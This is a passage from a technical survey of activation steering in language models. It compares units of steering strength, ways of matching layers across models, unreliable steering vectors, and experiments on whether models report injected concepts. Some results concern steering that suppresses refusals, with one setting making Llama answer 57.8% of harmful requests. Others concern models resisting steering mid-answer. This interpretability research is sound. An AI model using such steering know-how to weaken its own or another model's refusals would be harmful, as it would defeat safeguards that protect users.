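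Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions in eleven models with twelve concepts, including joy, evil and sycophancy. The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted, and the share of answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-curve. The models' loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M dominate at large strengths, but this held only for steering at the last layer. The theory therefore describes the shape of the curves better than it predicts where the peak lies in a given model, and a common unit would need that second prediction.

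### Matching the change in output

A researcher can avoid some of this by measuring the dose at the output. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, set the strength of every vector so that steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same average KL, written κ. For a weak push of length c along v̂,

κ ≈ ½c² · v̂ᵀFv̂

The Fisher information F describes how sensitive the output is to movement of the stream in each direction. If v̂ᵀFv̂ is four times as large for one vector as for another, the two differ fourfold in κ at equal length, and the researcher has to halve the first vector's length to make κ equal. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, may therefore change behaviour less than the real vector simply because it disturbs the output less.

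Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and kept κ between 0.09 and 0.11 for every vector. The real vector raised their behavioural score by 4.23, while 320 random directions raised it by 1.12 on average and none matched the real vector. They also built 320 vectors from the same examples after randomly swapping the two answers in each pair. Four of these beat the real vector, but all four pointed in a similar direction to it, with cosines above 0.80. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, random vectors matched by length had almost no effect. The two experiments differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but matching on length may exaggerate a steering vector's advantage over random ones.

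If effects were proportional to the push, the random directions' average would be close to zero, not 1.12, because any random direction is as likely as its opposite. The model was evidently already outside the range where proportionality holds. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from other data. They found that κ grew with the square of the coefficient, as the formula predicts, but the behavioural effect per unit of √κ wasn't constant. They describe matched KL as fixing "an operating point rather than a dose", so results at κ = 0.1 do not show what would happen at 0.2.

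When comparing models, matching on KL would also give more confident models larger doses, because they need a stronger push to reach the same κ. In the simplified theory above, κ for a weak push is half of α² times the variance of M over the model's next-token probabilities. A model that gives one of two tokens 99% therefore needs about five times the strength of a model split evenly between them to reach the same κ, if the difference in M between the tokens is the same in both models.

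Researchers also define KL differently. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures it on fixed texts. Its baseline is the unsteered output computed through the same sparse reconstruction, so reconstruction errors don't count as steering. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) starts from the KL of a whole answer, summed over every token the steered model writes. At 0.01 per token, a 50-token answer has a KL of 0.5 and a 200-token answer has a KL of 2, so a model that writes longer answers would appear more heavily steered. The choice of text also matters. In one sweep, Luo and colleagues found a KL of less than one ten-millionth on neutral prompts but a large effect on another of their measures.

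Luo and colleagues have also applied matched KL to several models. On new data about factual claims, steering raised the score by 0.37 in Qwen3-14B but lowered it by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. A difference in steering strength doesn't easily explain effects in opposite directions. But they tested one layer per model and added Gemma after seeing some of the other results, and they decline to attribute the difference to the model families.

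They withdrew an earlier claim about several models. They had classified the route by which steering took effect at three layers in each of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and all nine cases looked alike. But the Qwen2.5 reference cases they had set in advance failed to reproduce on independent data. A better unit of strength would not have solved this problem, because the classification was unreliable.

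### Matching the behaviour itself

The remaining option is to raise the strength in each model until the behaviour changes by a fixed amount. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) did this for SAE features related to refusal, recording the smallest strength at which each feature reached a threshold. Some features did not reach it within the range tested.

| Model and layer | Features that never reached the threshold |
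|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0% |

Llama was the only model in which every feature worked, but its features needed a higher strength on average than those in either Gemma model, which seems to make it the hardest to steer. The averages appear to leave out the features that never reached the threshold, which makes the Gemma models look easier to steer than they are. At layer 36, 46 of 100 features are missing. Including them would put the median near the top of the range for the features that succeeded, well above the reported median of 5.

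Matching on behaviour also means that researchers can't use that behaviour as an outcome, because they have made it equal across models. They can still compare side effects, such as lost accuracy or fluency.

### When two units rank the models differently

Lim and colleagues give the figures needed to compare two units in the same experiment. They steered five models towards saying that a question can't be answered. In each model, they chose a layer and then the smallest strength that reached 95% of the largest effect they could get with at most 10% invalid output.

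| Model | Median stream length | Raw coefficient | Fraction of stream length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35.1 | 22.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.8 | 37.4 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 269.9 | 175.4 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60,779 | 3,039 | 0.05 |

Gemma 3 needs 583 times as much steering as Llama when strength is measured in raw units, but a thirteenth as much when it is measured as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. Lim and colleagues searched lower fractions in Gemma 3 than in the other models, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because higher fractions produced too much invalid output in Gemma 3, and fractions of 0.20 and 0.35 were too weak in the other models.

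The raw coefficient is an unreliable unit, because rescaling a model's stream changes it without changing what the model does. It is unclear whether Gemma 3 really is so easy to steer. Its fraction would match Llama's if only a thirteenth of its stream length, or 0.6% of the squared length, mattered for this behaviour. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held a comparably large share of the variance in some models, but their evidence on Gemma is against this explanation. Of the ten models, the two Gemma 2 models had the lowest shares, at 70% and 78%. In published SAEs for Gemma 3, the share of variance left unexplained was about 2.1 times as high outside the largest direction as overall, which by their approximation means that this direction held only about half of the variance. An easy test of the explanation would be to remove the largest direction and measure the length of what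 remains.

It would be more serious if the ranking reversed between two defensible units. Suppose model A reaches half of its maximal effect at 0.07 of its stream length and model B at 0.10, so A is more potent in that unit. If A's streams are seven times as long as its natural contrasts, as in Zhou's model, A needs 0.49 of a contrast. If B's are three and a half times as long, B needs only 0.35, so B is more potent when strength is measured in contrasts. Both calculations are correct, so whether A is more potent than B depends on the unit as well as the models, and a paper that ranks them has to name the unit. If the ranking is the same in both units, the choice between them can't have produced it.

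Researchers who pick the unit after seeing the results can make any difference in potency vanish, since matching the models on behaviour does so by definition. The view that calibration removes differences is therefore testable only if researchers fix the unit without looking at the behaviour. Likewise, a difference in EC50 that remains in one unit is weak evidence that the models differ. Differences in efficacy and in sign are safer evidence because they don't depend on the unit. Researchers can also plot the behavioural effect directly against the loss of fluency or accuracy. This removes strength from the comparison but requires a measure of loss that is fair to both models.

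It is largely true that no single unit is best, because different questions call for different units. Someone repeating an experiment in the same model needs the raw coefficient. The natural contrast suits the question of whether a model's ordinary representation of fear affects its decisions, since half a contrast stays near the differences that real inputs produce and seven contrasts do not. Angle and length, reported together, suit questions about how a model stores a concept. Matched KL is best for testing whether one vector does something that other vectors in the same model do not, and matched behaviour is best for comparing side effects.

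The best default unit for comparing potency across models is the fraction of stream length, using the median length at the tokens that receive the vector. It needs no behavioural data and is unaffected by the scale of the stream. But it may be very misleading, as it is for Gemma 3, so a claim that one model is more potent than another should also hold when the researcher measures the dose in natural contrasts.

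## Whether layer choice creates or hides differences

Even with a shared unit of strength, a researcher can compare doses across two models only after deciding which layers to match. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. "The same layer" could mean the same layer number or the same fraction of the way through, and neither guarantees that the two layers perform the same function.

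Layer choice can reverse a finding. The refusal features in *Look Before You Steer* allow both comparisons. The table gives the share of features that did not raise the refusal rate by 10 points at any strength tested.

| Matched by | Layers compared | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer number | 20 and 20 | 12% | 3% |
| Fraction of depth | 22 (85%) and 36 (86%) | 27% | 46% |

The paper concludes that the larger model is easier to steer. It looks easier when the models are compared at the same layer number, but harder when they are compared at the same fraction of their depth. Every layer received the same raw coefficients, so differences in effective steering strength may have contributed to both results.

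### Four rules for matching layers

Matching by layer number makes sense only for models with equally many layers, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

The usual alternative is to match layers by fraction of depth. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed the fraction in advance at about 0.44, which is layer 14 in their two models with 32 layers and layer 21 in the one with 48. They then checked ten depths in each model. Their main finding, that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for steering towards it, held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Detection at the chosen layer was also nearly as good as at the best layer. These results support their finding well, but they wouldn't justify comparing the size of the models' steering effects at 0.44, because a concept can be easy to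 detect at a layer where steering works poorly.

Matching layers by relative depth is only approximate, even within a model family. Panickssery and colleagues found a best layer in the 32-layer Llama 2 that scales to layer 16 in the 40-layer version, but slightly earlier layers worked best there.

A researcher can instead choose the best layer for each model on held-out data, as Wu and colleagues did. This requires no assumption about which layers matter for a behaviour, and it suits claims about efficacy because it compares each model at its best layer. It also takes many more runs, and the result depends on how many settings the researcher tries.

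The remaining rule matches layers by what they compute. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to two models and trained a small network to predict each layer of one from a weighted mix of the other's layers. They tested 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. For models of similar size, the true activation was the closest match to the prediction 83% of the time. This fell to 73% when they instead matched layers by fraction of depth and trained the rest of the network as before.

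The learned maps broadly follow depth, but each layer draws on a band of layers in the other model, with weights that change with the prompt, so a layer often has no single counterpart. Accuracy fell substantially when Sudakov and colleagues kept only the most heavily weighted layer, but this exaggerates the problem, because they had trained that network to use many layers at once. The 73% is a fairer estimate of how well one-to-one matching can work. Their method improved most on matching by fraction of depth when the models came from different families, so matching by fraction of depth is least reliable where researchers have the fewest other ways to match layers.

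### What counts as the same mechanism

These rules disagree partly because they rest on different ideas of correspondence. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a finding about one model's mechanism to another model, and lists five ways in which components might correspond:

- functional: they do the same job
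- positional: they sit at the same layer, or at the same fraction of depth
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way
- configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations

Trott studied where attention heads that attend to the previous token form, and how they develop, in four sizes of Pythia. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in random seed. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in every size, but their position varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The same kind of component can therefore form in different layers of two models with the same architecture and training data.

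The evidence on position is weaker than the evidence on timing because the positional results changed when Trott measured the heads a different way. Trott also identified the heads by where they attend, without testing what they contribute to the model's predictions.

According to Trott, function is probably the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence. Layer number and fraction of depth both describe position, so a researcher who relies on either can mistake a difference in where a mechanism is for a difference in whether the model has it. Choosing the best layer for each model is closer to a functional match, but it hides differences in position unless the researcher also reports which layers were chosen.

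### The same grid two layers later

Changing the layer can also change the steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* used the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, most features worked at layer 22, but at layer 24 so much of the text was degenerate that the paper excludes the layer from its main analysis. The paper reports a residual stream length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, and concludes that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24.

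This explanation is incomplete. In the paper's formula, the coefficient multiplies only the feature's vector, so the same addition would be weaker relative to a longer residual stream vector. The addition would grow with the stream's length only if the experiment also multiplied the coefficient by that length, and then its relative strength would be equal at both layers. In that case, layer 24 tolerated an addition of the same relative strength less well than layer 22 did, perhaps because almost no layers remained to correct the damage.

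The collapse would have misled anyone who tested only layer 24. The paper's main claim is that features with many similar neighbours need less steering. The correlation supporting this claim was −0.51 at layer 22 but −0.13 at layer 24, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma-2-9B the grid had the opposite problem, because nearly half of the features at layer 36 needed more steering than its maximum. The paper recommends calibrating the grid for each layer.

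### Resistance to steering in a 70-billion-parameter model

The claim that a large Llama model resists steering depends heavily on the choice of layer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, define resistance as recovering mid-answer while the steering is still on. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards an unrelated SAE feature. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation.

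Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The resistance rate is the share of all answers that both contain a restart and have a last attempt that scores higher than the first.

| Model | Layer steered | Depth | Layers remaining | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 of 80 | 41% | 47 | 3.8% |
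| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | 13 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 of 46 | 48% | 24 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 16 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 of 26 | 62% | 10 | under 1% |

For each feature, McKenzie and colleagues searched for the strength at which first attempts scored 30 on average, so that every model faced a similar degree of disruption. This tuning made a large difference in the 70B model, whose resistance rate peaked at 1.0% when they applied one strength to all features.

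The researchers treated the models less evenly when choosing layers. They aimed for about 60% of depth, but SAEs for Gemma-2-27B were available only at layers 10, 22 and 34. They ran every experiment at both 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more resistance. This choice favours Gemma, so it biases the comparison against the headline result.

Llama-3.3-70B had an SAE at layer 50, which is 62.5% of depth and close to the target. McKenzie and colleagues took their steering vectors from that SAE but added them at layer 33, because this gave "higher-quality results" and made resistance easier to interpret. Using layer 33 favours the headline result, and they concede that choosing a layer after seeing favourable outcomes could introduce bias. They say they settled on layer 33 before their main ablation experiments, in which switching off 26 features lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.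 This protects the ablation result, but the bias could still affect the comparison between models.

The paper suggests that results were better at layer 33 because steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more computation in which to correct the disturbance. This explanation makes the problem worse. If it is right, earlier steering should increase resistance in any model, and the 70B model had about 47 layers left after the steering point while the others had 10 to 24. Some of that difference exists because the 70B model is deeper, and some because it was steered at layer 33 instead of layer 50. Running the 70B model at layer 50 and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 13 would separate the effect of depth from the effect of layer choice.

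Steering at one layer with vectors from another could also have distorted the result, but a further experiment makes this unlikely. McKenzie and colleagues built vectors from Wikipedia article titles at the steering layer itself and found a resistance rate of 3.6% (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%). They again steered at layer 33, so the experiment doesn't test whether the choice of steering layer affects resistance.

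Resistance in the 70B model is real, since none of the five models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. It is much less clear that smaller models lack it, because they may recover without announcing it, which the measure would miss. Restarting may also be largely a writing habit, since the unsteered 70B model restarted more often when McKenzie and colleagues gave it the start of an off-topic answer than it did under steering. They say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training, and the same applies to the steering layer. They also cite Ali and colleagues' finding that steering weakens in larger Llama 2 models. But Ali and colleagues swept the layers at one strength, while McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the strength and mostly used one layer per model, so neither study covers what the other left untested.

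### How little methods agree on the best layer

Choosing the best layer on held-out data would be straightforward if each model had one good layer for a given behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of depth, using five steering methods and five target behaviours. These are the layers they selected in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Target | ACE | CAA | DIM | LAT | PCA |
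|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 14 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Explicit bias | 18 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Implicit bias | 12 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Contradicting the given text | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Inventing facts | 24 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Siu and colleagues conclude that there is "not much agreement among methods". Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because "layer" means different things for different methods. CAA (from Panickssery and colleagues) and PCA (which uses the direction of greatest variance) add a vector at the selected layer. ACE resets one direction at that layer to a baseline value. DIM takes its direction from the selected layer but removes it throughout the model. LAT adds vectors at several layers up to the selected one.

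The layer selected for invented facts still differs between ACE (24), CAA (16) and PCA (14). Their scores at those layers were 0.115, 0.115 and 0.110 on 200 validation questions, a difference of at most one question. The standard error of each score is about 0.023, or four to five questions, so several layers may be equally good and the selection among them may be due to chance.

The rules for choosing a setting mattered more than the layer numbers. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. With this filter, the search selected layer 8 for Llama, where LAT made the model answer 1.2% of harmful requests in the validation set. Without it, the search selected layer 14, and the share was 57.8%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was 3.6% either way. Llama therefore looks slightly harder to steer than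 Qwen with the filter and far easier without it.

Qwen's result may be due to the added vectors being small relative to its residual stream. Siu and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1 and tried no coefficient above 3. Based on the stream lengths that Lim and colleagues measured in these two models, one such addition is about 38% of the stream's length in Llama and 4% in Qwen. The search covered similar layers in both models but very different relative strengths.

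*TopoSteer* (2026) notes that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the contrastive vector pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers. This weakens the case for treating opposite signs as evidence of a real difference between models, because a mismatch of layers, unlike a mismatch of strength, can reverse the sign of the effect.

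### The best of many layers

The highest score from many layers tends to be too high, because layers with lucky measurement errors are more likely to be picked. Suppose steering has a true success rate of 50% at every layer, and a researcher tests each layer on 100 yes-or-no questions. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 2 layers will overstate the true rate by about 3 points on average, the best of 10 by 8, the best of 32 by 10 and the best of 80 by 12.

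In practice the inflation is smaller, because researchers test every layer on the same questions and neighbouring layers behave alike. The estimated inflation is still much larger when researchers search layers in only one model. Searching 32 layers in one model and using a single fixed layer in the other adds about 10 points to the gap between them, while searching 80 layers in one and 32 in the other adds only about 2. More data also reduces the inflation. With nearly 5,000 answers per model, picking the better of two layers for Gemma-2-27B could have inflated its resistance rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point through chance alone. The concern is instead that resistance may really be higher at layer 33.

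Measuring the effect on new data removes the inflation from picking the best layer. When choosing among steering directions, Sadeghi and Becker picked the best one on one part of the data and required it to beat the standard direction by at least 10% on another. But new data can't make up for an unequal search. If a researcher tries every layer in one model and only three in another, the second model's result will be unbiased for the chosen layer but may still fall well short of what that model can do.

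Shortcuts for choosing layers can cause the same imbalance unintentionally. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, a measure of how well two groups are separated, and steers only at the top few. In its most reliable set-up, the top three layers recovered a median of 100% of the best layer's improvement, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. In a version based on the last token, the median was still 90%, but that figure came from Gemma and Llama. In Qwen, the top three layers remained far from the best one for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy. A researcher who used this version on all three models would steer Gemma and Llama near their best layers and Qwen at a poor one, and could easily report that Qwen is hard to steer.

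## When the steering vector or the behavioural test fails

Steering can fail even at a good layer and strength if the vector doesn't represent the intended concept. A behavioural test can miss a real effect or count nonsensical output as success. If either failure affects only one of two models, the models will look different.

### A formality vector that did nothing

*Same recipe, different curves*, a small 2026 test by bamdad on a personal blog, steered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A formality vector had almost no effect on Mistral in either direction. When bamdad extracted the vector again from different subsets, each containing 70% of the examples, the cosines between the resulting vectors were −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69, so the direction sometimes reversed. Sentiment vectors extracted from Mistral in the same way had a cosine of 0.95, and they did steer the model. The formality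 result is therefore poor evidence that Mistral is hard to steer on formality.

The formality vector doesn't seem to be noise, although the post calls it that. PCA, the extraction method, finds the line of greatest variance, but which end of that line means "formal" has to be chosen separately. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have cosines close to zero, so −0.81 and +0.69 are evidence of a shared line. If the three cosines compare three extractions with one another, reversing one vector makes all of them positive, with an average of 0.60. That is within the range of 0.55 to 0.64 that bamdad reports for the formality vectors in the other models at the same subset size.

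A wrong sign alone wouldn't explain the flat curve, because it would have made steering work in reverse. The vector may have captured some other contrast in the examples. Extracting it from more data would help settle this, since using 90% of the examples raised the formality cosine to 0.97 in Qwen and 0.83 in Llama.

The post's main claim is that dose-response curves differ in shape between models. Qwen's formality effect peaked when the added vector was 0.04 to 0.055 times as long as the residual stream, and reversed at higher strengths. Llama's effect kept rising up to 0.197, the last strength at which its text was still coherent. But bamdad used one vector for each model and concept, and measured formality by a rough count based on word choice. Llama's text was only borderline coherent at its peak, so a stricter limit would have lowered its best strength. Delisle and Tan also found that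 one direction in Qwen2.5-7B held nearly all the variance even without the first token, which could distort the measure of the vector's length relative to the residual stream. The result is a reason to run a larger test, and bamdad claims only that such differences exist.

### What makes a vector unreliable

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's master's thesis, has much more data, though all of it comes from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun measured the effect of steering on each test question separately. For about a third of the questions, steering moved the model away from the intended answer. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun compared the logits of the two answers instead of sampling text, so these reversals aren't sampling noise.

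An average effect hides such reversals. Steering might raise the logit difference by 1 on every question in model A, while in model B it raises the difference by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 3 on the rest. The average effect is 1 in both models, so a researcher who reported only the averages would call the models equally steerable.

Agreement between the examples' activation differences and separation of the two kinds of answer, which predict stronger steering, also predicted fewer reversals. Braun measured separation along the steering vector by d′:

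d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. When d′ is low, the groups overlap, and a push of fixed size is too small for some inputs and too large for others.

Agreement also determines how many examples a stable vector needs. If ρ is again the average cosine between equally long differences, a vector built from n examples has a cosine with the vector from unlimited data of about

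1 / √(1 + (1 − ρ)/(nρ))

In Braun's most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as their average, which implies a ρ of about 0.25. In the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long, so ρ was below about 0.06. With 15 examples, the formula gives a cosine of 0.91 for ρ = 0.25 and 0.71 for ρ = 0.0625. With 150 examples, it gives 0.99 and 0.95. This fits Braun's finding that about 150 examples were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets. The same number of examples can therefore produce a stable vector in one model but not in another.

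A stable vector can still steer poorly. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. In most datasets, vectors from prompts that had these instructions but no answer filled in reached a cosine above 0.95 with only 10 examples. Yet no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others. Because the instruction is the same in every example, a vector can represent it consistently without representing what drives the behaviour. This weakens bamdad's rule that a flat curve from a stable vector suggests a model that is hard to steer.

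It is harder to tell whether a better vector existed for the datasets where steering worked badly. Braun found that a direction chosen by linear discriminant analysis completely separated the two kinds of answer, even in a dataset where the steering vector did not. But Braun fitted and tested that direction on the same 1,000 activations, and each activation in this model has 4,096 coordinates. With fewer points than coordinates, some direction will nearly always separate any two groups, even random ones. Testing the direction on new examples would show whether it still separates the two kinds of answer.

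Because the thesis covers one model, it can't show how often bad vectors make models appear to differ. A comparison would need to report agreement and d′ for each model.

### What the test counts

Ceilings affect scores for generated text too. Without steering, Mistral scored 4.83 on bamdad's 0-to-5 formality scale, so only steering towards informality was a fair test.

Broken text can also score as a large effect. At layer 2, Mistral's formality appeared to change by 15.6, which should be impossible on a five-point scale. The coherence check rejected the text because it was repetitive. Without that check, Mistral would have ranked as the most steerable model instead of the least. Pinto's discarded condition, where nearly all the text had collapsed, carried a similar risk.

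The measured difference between models also depends on how researchers turn probabilities into answers. Suppose steering raises the probability of "yes" to 45% in one model and 55% in another. Always taking the most probable answer gives "yes" rates of 0% and 100%, while sampling answers in proportion to their probability gives rates of 45% and 55%.

These problems all bear on a contested question: whether language models can report a concept that a researcher has injected into their activations.

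### Can Claude models report an injected concept?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey added the vector at 1, 2, 4 or 8 times its natural length, at layers spread through each model, and ran 50 trials for each combination. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and then named the right concept.

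At their best settings, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded in about 20% of trials, more often than the older or smaller models. In Opus 4.1, success peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing. At high strengths it tended to talk about the concept without reporting the injection, or to produce garbled text.

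Lindsey tuned the layer and strength for each model, but seems to have reported the best setting on the same trials used to find it. With four strengths and ten layers, a model with a true success rate of 5% at every setting would reach about 13% at its best setting by luck. Small differences between the weaker models are therefore weak evidence that the models really differ. The result for Opus 4.1 is more secure, because another 50 trials with a different prompt gave 18%. That prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection.

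The scores also depend on a judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions gave an example of an acceptable answer in which the model described "being drawn to the idea of" the word. That is weaker than noticing an injected thought, and a model that tends to use such phrases could score higher because of it.

#### Willingness to claim a detection

Post-training strongly affects these scores. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained from the same base models to avoid refusals did better. Other variants of this kind often claimed to detect a thought when Lindsey had injected nothing.

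In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how often three versions of the model claimed to detect a thought, whether or not they named the right concept.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

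A researcher who looked only at trials with an injection would rank the base model far above the instruction-tuned one, although the base model can't tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The third row suggests that the instruction-tuned model carries information about the injection that it usually doesn't report. Two models with the same ability could get very different scores if one has learned more firmly to deny having thoughts.

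### A general push towards "yes"

The injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because the effect would appear only when a vector is injected. To test for it, researchers have to inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions.

Lindsey did this in Opus 4.1 with 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But with questions this easy, the model may favour "no" so strongly that even a strong push toward "yes" doesn't change its answers.

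In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, stopped, and then asked the model whether it had detected anything. With one prompt, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, an increase of about 4.4 in log-odds. The same shift in log-odds on a question where "yes" starts at 0.001% would raise it only to 0.08%. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on control questions with obvious answers, which made the injection look far more specific than it was, since the change reached 25.8 points on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

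Steering settings appear to matter in a small model. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, repeated Lindsey's test in Llama 3.1 8B and also reached 20% at the best setting, but averaged 3.3% across all settings. They concluded that this ability isn't limited to very large models. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, report that later work by Hahami's group found that a general shift towards affirmative answers explains at least part of the success on such yes-or-no questions. Results on harder tasks with ten sentences held up against this objection.

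The matching 20% figures for Opus 4.1 and Llama therefore don't show that the models are equally good at this. The two experiments also used different judges, and Lindsey sampled the answers while Hahami and colleagues took the most probable token at each step.

In their most striking result, Hahami and colleagues report that Llama classified the strength of an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Another weakness is that the 70% comes from a single coefficient, 9, for which the right answer is always "moderate". A model that always answered "moderate" would score 100% there without detecting anything. Over all settings, accuracy was 18.3%, below chance. Llama's answers would have to change with the coefficient to show that it perceives strength.

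A push towards "yes" is unlikely to explain all detection of injected concepts in larger models. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B usually detected, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. If detection depended only on a push along one "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two injections, but it detected both in 23.3% of pairs. A single direction still explains much of the detection, because the rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they swapped the vectors' components along the direction that best separated detected from undetected concepts. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length raised it by only 0.24.

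### A different ranking with each prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their test in two larger models. They injected concepts into roughly the middle third of the layers at raw strengths of 20, 10 and 2.5, which can't be compared between models. The prompt mattered a great deal. In one condition, it included a document arguing that language models can introspect. Accuracy in the table is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so 50% is chance.

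| Model | Raw strength | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama performs best of the three models without the document and worst with it. The document made Llama say "yes" in 97% of cases even when nothing had been injected. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said "yes" about 73% of the time with an injection, so its answers still depended on the injection, but the injection made it less likely to report one. Because Llama already said "yes" 97% of the time without an injection, an injection could hardly have raised that rate.

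The document strengthened the injection's effect in Qwen-32B, so the model's low starting point doesn't fully explain why the document helped. Without the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, or by about 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 4.4 with the document. The 39.9% figure is a probability read from the first word of the answer, so if the model always gave its most probable answer, it could still say "no" for most concepts.

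Asking a model which concept was injected avoids the bias towards answering "yes", but it introduces a bias towards particular concepts. Qwen-32B chose "programming" from a list of nine concepts 99.7% of the time when that was correct. It also chose "programming" in 43% of all trials, although it was correct in only a ninth of them. "Love" had a hit rate of only 38.9%, but it was the clearer detection relative to how often the model chose each concept overall. The model chose "love" eight times as often when it was correct as it did overall, compared with about 2.3 times for "programming".

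### Calibrating each model

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues published a test that avoids several of these problems. They showed a model ten words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer from the first token, so they didn't need a judge. A general push towards "yes" also can't help the model choose the right word.

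They also calibrated the layer and relative strength for each model on separate words. The best settings were the fourth layer at 3 times the length of the residual stream in Qwen3-4B, the first layer at 6 times in Llama-3.1-8B, and the first layer at 5 times in Gemma-3-12B. The next table shows how often each model chose the right word and, in brackets, how often it gave a false alarm on trials without an injection.

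| Labels for the ten words | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 48% (3%) | 72% (30%) | 84% (7%) |
| Letters in order | 62% (7%) | 46% (3%) | 70% (0%) |
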